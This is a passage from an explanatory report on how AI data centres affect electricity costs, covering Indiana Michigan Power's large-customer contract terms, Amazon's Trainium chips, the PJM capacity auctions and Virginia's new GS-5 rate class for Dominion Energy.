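| Minimum annual bill for a 1,000 MW customer | $173 million | $332 million |

Billing demand is normally the customer's highest 15-minute use in the month. Under the settlement, it can't fall below 80% of contract capacity, or below 80% of the highest billing demand in the previous 11 months. A data centre that contracts for 1,000 MW but peaks at 500 MW still pays demand charges on 800 MW.

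The dollar figures come from Ben Inskeep of Citizens Action Coalition, who estimated that the same customer's normal annual bill would be $492 million. The guaranteed part is 67% of that despite the 80% floor, presumably because a customer who uses less power also pays less for fuel.

After five years, a customer can cut its contract capacity by up to 20% without penalty if it gives 41 months' notice. For a 2.2 GW contract, that would be up to 440 MW. Making a larger cut or ending the contract requires 42 months' notice and an exit fee. The commission's only change was to require its approval whenever I&M and a customer agree on a cut of more than 20%.

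Large customers must also post collateral worth 24 times their highest monthly bill, excluding fuel, unless they have high credit ratings and ample cash. Amazon almost certainly qualifies for this exemption, so the requirement matters mainly for smaller developers, who are also the most likely to fail.

These terms guarantee I&M some revenue, but the settlement left later cases to decide which customers pay for its new plants. When I&M sought approval for its new generation, Fort Wayne and other cities asked the commission to assign the cost directly to large customers, and Citizens Action Coalition wanted them to bear at least 80% of it. The final agreement did neither, but the cities and the coalition did not oppose it. I&M will set extra income from large loads against the cost of plants in the programme and carry the balance forward. The commission will divide the cost among households,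 businesses and data centres in a later rate case, which I&M must file with figures for a year ending no later than December 2031.

For now, the data centres appear to be helping other customers. In August 2026 I&M proposed to cut its charges by $59 million in 2027, which would save a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month about $100 a year, and then to freeze residential rates for three years. The company attributes this to revenue from large customers, including data centres, and expects a decision on the proposal in June 2027 (Indiana Michigan Power, 2026).

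That is good evidence that a large customer can lower bills while a utility still has spare capacity on its existing system, but weaker evidence about the 2030s. The freeze would end around the time Rockport opens, shortly before the commission decides how to divide the postponed costs. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, while the minimum contract term is at most 17 years, including the build-up period. If Amazon left after that, I&M would have to find another buyer for the power or ask its other customers to cover the plant's remaining costs.

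Amazon's other large Indiana campuses are in the territory of a neighbouring utility, NIPSCO, which has proposed separating the data centres' costs more strictly from those of other customers. A sister company, GenCo, would build plants for the data centres and sell the power to NIPSCO under a dedicated contract. Yussman (2026) notes that this would nearly double NIPSCO's total load and generating capacity. The strength of the separation depends on the contract, but the plan would settle at the start how costs are divided, whereas I&M's customers will have to wait years to find out.

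### What Amazon's own chips change

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, developed Trainium2 with Anthropic engineers and tailored it to a complex like New Carlisle, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Each chip is simpler and less powerful than Nvidia's latest, but Amazon believes it can get more computing power from the same electricity by fitting twice as many into a data centre.

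Epoch AI's figures, however, show that New Carlisle's first sixteen buildings need about 1.33 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.81 at Abilene, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. For each unit of peak arithmetic speed, Trainium2 can read about 30% more data from memory per second than an H100, which helps with inference. Trainium3 reduces the power needed to about 0.96 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, on Epoch AI's assumptions.

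Amazon's clearest gain from designing its own chips is probably a lower price. Nvidia has recently kept more than 70% of its revenue after paying to make its products, so a buyer that can design an adequate chip could save a lot. Epoch AI's cost estimates can't show how much Amazon saves. They come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at both New Carlisle and Colossus 2, which suggests that Epoch AI applies the same rate to both.

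Amazon also avoids waiting for Nvidia's deliveries, though developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Google has used its own chips, called TPUs, for more than a decade, and Anthropic rents those too. Microsoft and Meta have also designed AI chips but still rely mainly on Nvidia, as does xAI.

### The same factories in Taiwan

All these companies depend on TSMC. It makes Trainium2 with its 5-nanometre process and Trainium3 with its 3-nanometre process, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. In the next step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, which carries data between them over thousands of short connections. A Trainium2 package holds two processor dies and four HBM stacks with 96 gigabytes in total, so the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips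 at New Carlisle contain about 4.4 million stacks.

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can supply those memory stacks. Amazon avoids dependence on Nvidia by designing its own processor, but it competes with Nvidia for factory time, packaging lines and memory.

Memory became especially scarce in 2026. A gigabyte of HBM uses roughly three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. As manufacturers moved production to HBM, they made less memory for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers, and contract prices for ordinary memory rose by well over half in the first quarter. SK Hynix had sold its planned 2026 output by October 2025. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM by December, when it also announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. New memory factories take years to build, and Micron did not expect wafers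 from its first new one in Idaho until 2027. China's chipmakers face a worse shortage because US export controls restrict their access to HBM.

Only a small part of advanced production has moved to the United States. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024 and produced its first Blackwell wafer there in October 2025. It originally planned that factory for 20,000 wafers a month, while its 3- and 5-nanometre lines in Taiwan can make more than ten times as many. Under schedules announced by early 2026, TSMC would begin 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027. In 2028, Amkor would open an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, and SK Hynix would start packaging HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana.

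Until those plants open, even processors made in Arizona generally have to go to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan were blockaded, the chips already at New Carlisle would keep running, but Amazon would struggle to get enough chips for the next 14 buildings.

### Abilene and a cancelled expansion

The Abilene campus in Texas is part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The data-centre developer Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

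| November 2026 | New Carlisle | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner and user | Amazon; Anthropic | Oracle; OpenAI |
| AI chips | Amazon Trainium | Nvidia Blackwell |
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 818,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Main power supply | Utility | On-site gas and the grid |

Abilene has about 25% more compute than New Carlisle but about 20% less IT power. Four of Abilene's eight buildings were running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The November estimate of Abilene's compute matches the amount planned for all eight. Local wind farms provide some of its grid power. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites use on-site gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection, which probably makes those sites more expensive.

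OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW of total power but decided by April 2026 to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Crusoe, the developer, soon had another customer when Microsoft partnered with it on the adjacent 900 MW site. I&M may take longer to replace a data centre customer that cancels after construction of a power plant has begun, particularly if it cancels because demand for AI is falling.

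## The PJM capacity auctions and the price of electricity in 13 states

Indiana Michigan Power arranges its own capacity, but most utilities in the PJM region buy theirs through an auction that PJM runs. The region has 67 million people and stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. The auction sets the price that power plants are paid for capacity. That price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year, and it has been above $300 in the three auctions since.

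Monitoring Analytics, which independently assesses whether PJM's markets are competitive, attributes 46% of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Most of that cost comes from data centres that were not yet built when the auctions took place.

### How the auction sets a price

Each auction covers a delivery year, from June to the following May. PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead, but it has been on a compressed schedule and held the 2027/28 auction only about 18 months ahead. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure to New Jersey's utility regulator.

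PJM first forecasts peak demand. Its statistical model uses past demand, weather, economic growth and trends in equipment such as electric cars and rooftop solar panels. PJM adds most data-centre growth to the forecast separately, based on what utilities report about large new customers.

PJM then works out how much capacity it needs to meet that demand reliably, which by its standard means falling short on no more than one day in ten years. It does this by simulating 40,300 years of weather, demand and breakdowns. For 2028/29, it concluded that installed capacity should exceed peak demand by 20%.

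Plants sometimes fail, and wind, sunshine and stored energy can run out, so PJM credits each type of plant with only part of its rated capacity. Auction results use these accredited megawatts. An eight-hour battery counted for 70% of its rating in 2027/28. For 2028/29, PJM needed about 199,000 MW of installed plants to cover a forecast peak of 166,000 MW, and it counted those plants as 156,013 MW of accredited capacity.

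Most customers have no way to bid for reliability, so PJM draws a demand curve for them. The curve adopted for 2028/29 sets a maximum price when supply is 99% of the requirement or less. As supply rises, the price falls to half the maximum at 101.5% of the requirement and to zero at 106%. PJM sets the maximum at 1.15 times the annual cost of a new gas turbine, minus 0.75 times the turbine's expected net earnings from selling electricity and related services. The maximum can't go below 20% of the turbine's cost.

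Owners of power plants then offer capacity at the lowest price they would accept. Nearly all existing plants must take part, and PJM limits their offers because it could not meet demand without the largest owners. PJM accepts offers from the lowest price upwards until they meet the demand curve. The price at that point is paid to every accepted plant, so an owner who offered capacity at $50 still gets $325 if that is the clearing price.

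Since the 2026/27 auction, a temporary cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 have overridden the curve. They originated in an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The exact limits vary from year to year with the credit PJM gives a gas turbine.

### Why a small shortage costs so much

The demand curve is steep near the requirement. For 2028/29, the price falls from its maximum to half that level as supply increases by only 3,900 MW. Within that range, losing supply equal to 1% of the requirement raises the price by a fifth of the maximum, unless the temporary cap limits the increase.

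PJM used to have a surplus of power plants, which protected customers from this part of the curve. It turned down offers totalling 22,288 MW in the auction for 2022/23, 8,530 MW for 2024/25 and only 1,020 MW for 2025/26. With so few unused offers left, extra demand could do little but raise the price.

The higher price then applies to all the capacity PJM buys. PJM bought about 135,700 MW for 2025/26, so each extra dollar per megawatt per day cost about $50 million over the year. The $241 increase added about $12 billion, most of it for plants that were already running.

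The table gives results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). New supply means new, upgraded and reactivated plants.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Estimated price without cap | Total cost | New supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no temporary cap | $2.2 billion | n/a | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no temporary cap | $14.7 billion | n/a | none |
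| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 2,987 MW | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 774 MW | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 525 MW | 6,831 MW |

The 2024/25 price was unusually low. Capacity had cleared at $164.77 for 2018/19 and $140 for 2021/22, so the 2027/28 price was more than eleven times the 2024/25 price but only about twice the 2018/19 price.

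For 2028/29, PJM expects to have 14.7% more installed capacity than peak demand, less than the 20% it wanted. This shortfall raises the risk of running out of power in extreme weather or when several plants fail, but does not make blackouts certain.

### What the price cap saved

The monitor estimated that the 2026/27 auction would have cost $3.2 billion more without the cap, according to Utility Dive. PJM estimated from simulations that the extra cost would have been $9.9 billion for 2027/28 and $13.3 billion for 2028/29. By these estimates, the cap saved about $26 billion over three auctions.

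The cap excluded very little capacity. Without it, PJM would have bought about 800 MW more for 2027/28 and only 77 MW more for 2028/29. Recent estimates put the cost of a new gas plant as high as $3,000 per kilowatt, so building 77 MW would cost up to around $230 million. Customers would have paid an extra $13.3 billion in a single year to get those 77 MW through the auction.

PJM made this comparison by rerunning the auctions with the offers it had received, and it notes that owners might have offered differently without a cap. A higher price might also have persuaded developers to start new plants for later years. The simulations are good evidence that the cap saved money in the short run, but they can't measure the effect on investment.

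### From the auction to a household bill

PJM charges each utility or electricity supplier for its customers' share of demand in the grid's five highest summer hours, and the supplier passes the charge on to them (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). At a price of $28.92 per megawatt per day, a household that uses 3 kilowatts during those hours would pay about $32 a year for capacity (0.003 × 365 × $28.92). It would pay $296 at $269.92, and $365 at $333.44, the capped price for 2027/28. Without the cap, it would pay $580 that year.

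A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW would pay $12.2 million a year for capacity at $333.44 per megawatt-day. By Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $3 billion to build, so the capacity charge is too small to deter its owner. The data centre would pay 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for capacity. An average home using 10,650 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about 3.4 cents, because more of its use falls in peak hours.

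Actual bills have risen by less than the example suggests, for several reasons.

- Auction prices take effect later. The price in force in December 2026 is $329.17, and customers will not start paying $333.44 until June 2027.
- Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so a higher auction price may cost them little. PJM warns that the $16.4 billion total for 2028/29 is therefore not what customers will actually pay.
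- Some areas started from a higher price. Capacity in the eastern zone that includes New Jersey cost $53.60 for 2024/25, so the example household there would have gone from $59 a year to $296.
- Energy, transmission and local wires make up most of a bill, and those charges did not rise ninefold.

The capacity cost, averaged over all the electricity used in PJM, rose from $4.16 per megawatt-hour in May 2025 to $18.12 in June, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). That would cost the average home about $150 more a year, compared with $264 for the 3-kilowatt household. The PJM-wide average includes factories and other customers with steadier demand.

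New Jersey utilities rely heavily on the auction, and average bills there rose by 17–20% in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues attribute only part of that rise to capacity prices. The next auction, for 2026/27, had a smaller effect. An automated news summary by AllMind AI gives an unsourced estimate that it would raise some customers' bills by 1.5–5%. That range is plausible, since the example household would pay $65 more that year, or 3.6% of a $1,800 annual bill.

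### Wholesale costs in 2025 and 2026

Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) shows that capacity was the fastest-growing part of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, but energy costs rose more in dollar terms.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 25.6 | 40.0 | 14.4 |
| Capacity | 2.8 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| Transmission | 13.9 | 15.0 | 1.1 |
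| Other services and administration | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 43.5 | 67.0 | 23.5 |

Fuel and similar supplies accounted for 58.5% of the increase in the average real-time energy price. Applied to the whole energy bill, that share comes to about $8.4 billion, slightly more than the increase in capacity costs. There is therefore a good case for blaming fuel for higher bills, but fuel does not explain the ninefold rise in the capacity price.

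Costs rose further in 2026. From January to July, wholesale power cost $56.7 billion, up from $38 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026). The average price rose 46% to $116.53 per megawatt-hour, while average demand grew by only 2.2%. The monitor attributed $10.48 of that price, or 9%, to the effect of data centres on capacity costs. That figure excludes their effect on energy and transmission costs, so their full contribution was probably larger.

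### Rerunning the auctions without data centres

The monitor estimates how much data centres added to the cost of each auction by rerunning it with their demand removed from the forecast. In the rerun, PJM needs less capacity, so the demand curve shifts to a smaller quantity and meets the offers at a lower price. The monitor attributes the difference in total cost to data centres.

Existing data centres are those whose demand is already in the baseline forecast. "Forecast data centres" refers to the additional demand that utilities expect by the delivery year. The megawatt figures below come from the monitor's January 2026 presentation and measure demand, not accredited capacity.

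| Delivery year | Existing data centres | Forecast data centres | Cost attributed to both | Share of auction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 3,273 MW | 4,654 MW | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 4,101 MW | 7,892 MW | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 4,053 MW | 13,018 MW | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | n/a | n/a | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The four amounts add up to $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive.

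The cost attributed to data centres fell even as their demand more than doubled, mainly because of the price cap. The 2027/28 auction cost $16.4 billion with data centres in the forecast and would have cost about $9.9 billion without them. Without the cap, the auction would have cost $26.3 billion, and the monitor's method would have attributed about $16 billion of that to data centres.

Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 came from data centres that did not yet exist. Over the first three auctions, forecast data centres accounted for $21.3 billion and existing ones for about $1.8 billion.

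In 2027/28, that split depended little on which group the monitor removed first. Removing only the existing data centres would have reduced the requirement by about 3,750 MW of accredited capacity, but the auction would still have been almost 2,800 MW short, so the price would have stayed at the cap.

A harder objection is that any other demand of the same size, such as air conditioning, would have added as much to the shortage. Data centres are singled out because they account for nearly all the growth in demand. PJM's peak forecast rose by 5,250 MW between the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions, and Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025) attributes 5,100 MW of that to data centres. If households' demand is roughly unchanged and their capacity charge has multiplied, it is reasonable to ask who caused the increase.

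Households share the $29.4 billion with businesses and data centres. Even if every forecast data centre had opened by 2027/28, data centres would make up only about a tenth of peak demand, so other customers would pay about 90% of the higher cost for that year.

The reruns also assume that the same plants would have made the same offers. Without data centres, prices would have stayed lower and owners would probably have closed more old plants, pushing prices up again. The monitor's figures are therefore more reliable for a single auction than for prices after several years without data-centre growth.

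### Modelling errors and the shortage of new plants

The most detailed alternative explanation is SemiAnalysis's *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). It reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and concludes that PJM credits existing plants with about 3.8 GW too little capacity. Gas turbines produce more power in cold air, and owners have prepared their plants better for winter since Storm Elliott in December 2022, when many failed.

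By their estimate, correcting the model would have saved $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction, even though PJM would have bought only 14 MW less capacity. It would have saved another $4.9 billion in 2026/27, when PJM would have bought 0.8 GW less. Small changes in quantity can save this much because the demand curve is steep and every plant receives the same price.

PJM answers that there is too little evidence that owners have solved the problem of many plants failing together. If PJM ignored Elliott and similar storms, it could underestimate the risk of a winter shortage. The consultancy E3, which PJM hired to review the model, found room for improvement but judged it generally reasonable.

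The market monitor partly agrees with SemiAnalysis. It has argued that failures during past storms may no longer be a good guide to future ones, because PJM now orders plants to start earlier when severe weather is coming. But it still considers data-centre growth the main reason for the high prices and the shortfall.

The two estimates overlap. For 2025/26, the monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centres and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to modelling. These add up to $16 billion, more than the auction's total cost of $14.7 billion. Because the demand curve is steep, either removing data centres or crediting existing plants with more capacity could have prevented much of the same increase.

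Modelling explains much less of the results of the two latest auctions. An extra 3.8 GW would still have left the 2028/29 auction about 3 GW short, with the price still at the cap. Removing data centres has a much larger effect, because the existing and forecast data centres in the 2027/28 auction required about 15.8 GW of accredited capacity, more than twice that year's shortfall.

Plant closures help explain the first price jump. The rated capacity of power plants in PJM fell from 191 GW for 2024/25 to 186 GW for 2025/26. But it recovered to 193 GW for 2028/29, so closures cannot explain the current shortage. Some coal plants are still closing, which makes the shortage worse.

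The slow arrival of new plants matters more. PJM gained only 774 MW of new supply in the 2027/28 auction, while forecast demand grew by 5,250 MW. PJM blames surging data-centre demand and global supply-chain problems. Boswall and colleagues also blame PJM for taking too long to connect new plants and for holding auctions too close to the year when the plants must be ready.

Developers may not build new plants even when the capacity price is high. At the price cap, a gas turbine receives about $94 a year in capacity payments for each kilowatt of its rated capacity. A plant that costs $3,000 per kilowatt to build would need 32 years of these payments to cover that cost, before interest. It would also earn money from selling electricity, but the auction guarantees the capacity price for only one year. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos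 of the consultancy Aurora Energy argues that the auction is failing both to bring in new plants and to encourage customers to cut their demand.

Boswall and colleagues propose separate auctions for new and existing plants, so that a high price for new plants would not raise payments to existing ones. Supporters of a single price reply that it encourages owners to offer capacity at its real cost. If each owner received only its own offer price, owners would try to guess the highest price PJM would accept. That argument is stronger when several plants compete to supply the last megawatt than when PJM needs almost every available plant.

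Data-centre growth was much more expensive than it had to be because developers could not build power plants as quickly as data centres, and because all customers paid a single capacity price. Bowring proposes making data centres bring their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction, so that the shortage they cause would not raise the price everyone else pays.

### Forecasts of data centres that may never open

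PJM has to buy capacity before it knows which data centres will open. For 2027/28, the capacity it bought fell short of its reliability standard by the equivalent of about 7,000 MW of demand. PJM would have met the standard if forecast data-centre demand had been 54% lower.

The demand forecast used in the December 2025 auction, which covered 2027/28, was already about a year old. Stu Bresler, a senior PJM executive, said after the auction that the next forecast could be significantly lower, partly because of stricter checks on large projects. Instead, the forecast for the 2028/29 auction was 1,375 MW higher, though this was a much smaller increase than the previous year's 5,250 MW.

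PJM's forecast is not obviously too high. Peak demand was 156,256 MW in 2025, so it would have to grow by 2.6% a year to reach the 164,600 MW that PJM forecast for 2027/28. Average demand grew by 3.7% in 2025 and 2.2% in the first seven months of 2026. But one hot or mild summer can move the peak by several percent, and total demand is a poor guide to whether a particular data centre will open on time.

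PJM now has a stricter test for including large loads in its auction forecasts. A project of at least 50 MW counts as firm if the customer has committed money and has an electricity service obligation, a construction commitment or a long-term supply commitment. PJM may leave other projects out. It has also hired consultants to make an independent forecast for 2027 to 2047. Charles River Associates (2026) combines information about individual projects with estimates of the wider market.

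Better checks will not remove all the risk. Boswall and colleagues report that many developers have given up on PJM and are going to other regions or planning their own power plants. PJM later holds smaller auctions to adjust for changes in supply and demand, but customers still pay the high price set in the main auction. The monitor considers data centres' effect on costs through May 2028 to be irreversible.

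### The December 2026 auction

PJM opened bidding for 2029/30 on 9 December 2026, after refusing requests to delay. PJM (2026) announced that bidding closes on 15 December and results are due on 22 December. The price must fall between a floor of $181.91 and a cap of $337.83 per megawatt-day. That is between $199 and $370 a year for a household using 3 kilowatts at peak times.

PJM had intended to leave new data centres out of this auction, but dropped that plan after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, rejected a related proposal in October. PJM had also planned an emergency purchase of extra capacity. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported a delay in September after FERC approved only part of the plan. FERC has since postponed the purchase until spring 2027.

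State ratepayer advocates and the monitor then urged PJM to postpone the December auction until it could remove data centres from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The PJM board refused on 25 November. It said that only FERC could postpone the auction, that such a late change would disrupt the market, and that the states were generally responsible for deciding how to divide wholesale costs among retail customers.

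Two days later, consumer advocates from Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois filed a complaint with FERC. They want PJM to buy capacity for large data centres separately and to keep the price cap when it holds the postponed auction. PJM replied that all forecasts are uncertain and that the advocates had not shown this one to be unreliable enough to justify a delay.

The monitor estimates that including data centres in the auction will add $5–10 billion to its cost. This is plausible, because the amount of capacity PJM bought for 2028/29 would cost $7.9 billion more at the price cap than at the floor. To reach the upper end of the estimate, data centres would have to increase the amount of capacity PJM buys as well as the price. The advocates point out that the cap does not limit that amount.

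FERC set 17 December as the deadline for responses to the complaint, two days after bidding closes. The advocates had asked for a decision by 8 December because court rulings and FERC's own practice make it hard to rerun an auction or refund customers after the results are out.

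## Virginia: who pays for the grid that data centres use

PJM leaves each state to decide how households, businesses and data centres share the cost of power. Virginia has more at stake in that decision than any other state. Its northern counties are the world's largest data-centre market and held 13% of reported global capacity in 2024, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's policy research body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC).

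Many of these data centres are customers of Dominion Energy, a utility that owns power plants but also buys energy and capacity through PJM. In November 2025 Dominion's regulator, the State Corporation Commission (SCC), created a separate rate class for the utility's largest customers. From January 2027, new customers in that class must sign 14-year contracts and pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. The SCC has not yet decided how much of the cost of new power plants and long-distance lines the class should bear.

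### How a utility divides its costs

A utility adds up what it expects to spend on plants, wires and staff, plus a return for its investors, and the regulator decides how much of the total customers should pay. For 2026, Dominion asked for $822 million more in base rates, which exclude fuel and transmission. The Virginia State Corporation Commission allowed $566 million, along with a 9.8% return on shareholders' money, in its *Final Order* (2025).

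Dominion splits its costs into generation, transmission and distribution, and divides each part among classes of similar customers. It has one class for households and four main classes for businesses of different sizes, from GS-1 to GS-4. It can charge some costs, such as that of a substation serving one data centre, directly to the customer that caused them, but it needs a formula to divide the rest.

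Most formulas depend on demand at peak times, because the peak determines how many plants and lines the utility needs. A data centre draws nearly as much power in April as in July, while households use far more in very hot or cold weather. A formula that counts only the summer peak therefore gives households a larger share of the cost than one that averages the peaks of all twelve months.

Dominion uses the twelve monthly peaks to allocate transmission costs. For power plants it uses the average and excess method, which combines each class's average demand with the amount by which its peak exceeds that average. In its 2025 order, the SCC told Dominion to develop three alternatives for its next base-rate review. It suggested that one of them should consider the peaks in at least six months, which would probably move some costs from households to data centres.

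### When a data centre lowers bills and when it raises them

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion and sells 20 TWh of electricity a year. A new data centre then uses 5 TWh a year, a steady draw of about 570 MW. For simplicity, the table leaves out fuel and applies the same rate to every customer.

| | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Cost per kWh | Household using 1,000 kWh a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
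| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 20 TWh | 5.0 cents | $50 |
| Existing plants and lines suffice | $1.0 billion | 25 TWh | 4.0 cents | $40 |
| Utility has to build more | $1.4 billion | 25 TWh | 5.6 cents | $56 |
| Data centre leaves after the utility has built more | $1.4 billion | 20 TWh | 7.0 cents | $70 |

If the system has room, the household saves $10 a month, but if the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on plants and lines, the household pays $6 a month more. The household breaks even if the extra spending is $250 million a year, which is what the data centre would pay at the old rate of 5 cents.

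A regulator can prevent the $6 increase by charging the data centre directly for the new equipment. Preventing the $20 increase in the last row also requires a contract that obliges the data centre to keep paying after it leaves.

### What the legislature's auditors found in 2024

JLARC worked on its study for a year and conducted more than 300 interviews, the Fredericksburg Free Press reported. JLARC hired the consultancy E3 to model the grid and check whether data centres were paying for the service they received. E3 independently calculated how much of Dominion's costs each customer class should bear and compared the result with the utility's figures.

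E3's and Dominion's cost allocations matched closely. Both assigned 26% of generation costs to GS-4, the class that contained most data centres. E3 assigned GS-4 18% of transmission costs, while Dominion assigned it 16%. E3 calculated households' share as 53%, and Dominion calculated it as 55%. E3 also examined two electric cooperatives, and JLARC concluded that data centres were paying their full cost of service.

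But that conclusion was about whole classes, and GS-4 also included factories and other large businesses. Dominion later divided the class for the SCC, using 2024 figures. Dominion earned a return of 6.28% on its investment in serving the customers that will move to the new class, and 20.75% on its investment in serving the rest of GS-4. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01% and 22.41%. The other large customers paid enough above the cost of serving them to make the class as a whole look balanced.

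The data centres' overall shortfall was fairly small. If Dominion's debt costs 4.5%, its allowed return on debt and equity together is about 7.3%, one percentage point more than the data centres provided. The transmission shortfall was larger but is harder to measure, because Dominion calculated it with the average-and-excess method, not the method it uses to set transmission rates.

JLARC expected households to pay more as demand grew. It forecast that Virginia's electricity demand would double within ten years if nothing limited its growth. The table shows the resulting increase, in 2024 dollars, in monthly generation and transmission charges for a Dominion household using 1,000 kWh a month. Such a household paid about $90 a month in these charges in 2023.

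| Data-centre demand that utilities manage to serve | Increase by 2030 | Increase by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| All of the forecast | $22–23 | $33–37 |
| Half of the forecast | $6–7 | $14 |

JLARC thought the higher case very difficult to achieve. Even the lower one would require 80–90% more generating capacity by 2040 and 36% more transmission capacity. The estimates exclude distribution and many local transmission projects. JLARC recommended considering a separate rate class for data centres, but warned that no rate class could fully protect households from higher energy prices. Stopping construction in Virginia might not help, since data centres built elsewhere in PJM would also push prices up.

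### Virginia bills since the study

Shortages raised prices sooner than JLARC's gradual projections might suggest. PJM's capacity price rose ninefold in June 2025. A household served by Dominion and using 1,000 kWh a month paid $149.92 in July 2025. The SCC's order added $11.24 to that monthly bill in January 2026 and will add another $2.36 in January 2027, a total increase of 9%.

Data centres probably account for only a small part of that 9%. Distribution makes up $341 million of the $566 million increase for 2026, and JLARC found that data centres pay for most of their own distribution equipment. The SCC cited higher prices for materials and labour. It also counted Dominion's forecast spending on data centres only for projects with signed supply contracts or with signed or pending construction agreements. Dominion can ask to recover the rest later if it spends the money.

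Fuel costs have also added to bills. In September 2026 the SCC approved bonds to cover $1 billion that Dominion had spent on fuel but not yet collected from customers (Locke, 2026, *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs*). Customers will repay the bonds. By then, Dominion was seeking another rate increase, and its merger with NextEra Energy was awaiting SCC approval (Locke, 2026, *Energy bills are up in Virginia*).

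Under Dominion's latest long-term plan, bills would rise by more than $100 over 20 years as data-centre demand grows (Locke, 2026, *Data center demand surges*). This figure is not directly comparable with JLARC's estimate of $14–37. Dominion's plans cover the whole bill, and the 2024 plan included inflation, whereas JLARC tried to isolate the effect of data centres in constant dollars.

### Dominion's new class for large customers

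The new class, GS-5, is for customers with demand of at least 25 MW on one site. They must also have a load factor of at least 75%, meaning that their average use is at least three-quarters of their peak. Data centres usually meet this test, while a factory that closes at night would not. The order sets these terms:

| | GS-5 |
|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 |
| Contract length | 14 years, including up to 4 years to build up demand |
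| Minimum transmission and distribution charges | 85% of contracted demand |
| Minimum generation charge | 60% of contracted demand |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, reduced by up to 70% for customers with good credit |
| Reducing contracted demand | Up to 20% free, plus 30% if another customer takes it over; 36 months' notice each time |
| Leaving early | Exit fee covering the remaining minimum charges |

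A data centre that contracts for 100 MW but uses only 50 MW will pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation. It must also post $150 million in collateral, or as little as $45 million if its credit is excellent, and Dominion will release a fourteenth of this each year. The lower minimum for generation is reasonable, because Dominion can use a power plant to serve other customers, whereas a line built for one campus may be worth little without that campus.

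The threshold is lower than Indiana's 70 MW, so the terms cover smaller data centres. But the contract and collateral rules apply only to customers that sign and first take service in 2027 or later. Minimum charges also apply to existing customers in the class, except those that Dominion served before 2016. Before the new terms take effect, existing customers can reduce their contracted demand once without penalty.

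Virginia lets some large customers buy generation from a competing supplier, which could leave Dominion with plants it built for customers who have since left. The SCC removed most of that risk by making new GS-5 customers pay the minimum generation charge even if they buy elsewhere. The commission reasoned that Dominion has to plan for their possible return and that plants take years to build. Some customers that had already switched, or had given notice that they would, are exempt.

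GS-5 mainly protects against the situation in the last row of the example, in which a data centre leaves behind equipment that others must pay for. As in Indiana, the contract ends before customers have finished paying for the plants and lines, which takes 20 to 40 years. After the contract ends, only customers that stay continue to pay minimum charges.

The new class does less to address the case in the third row, where a data centre stays and everyone shares the cost of expansion. The SCC kept Dominion's existing method of dividing plant costs and will consider the alternatives in the 2027 review. Separate accounts for GS-5 will at least make it easier to see whether its members pay enough.

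### Who pays for new transmission lines

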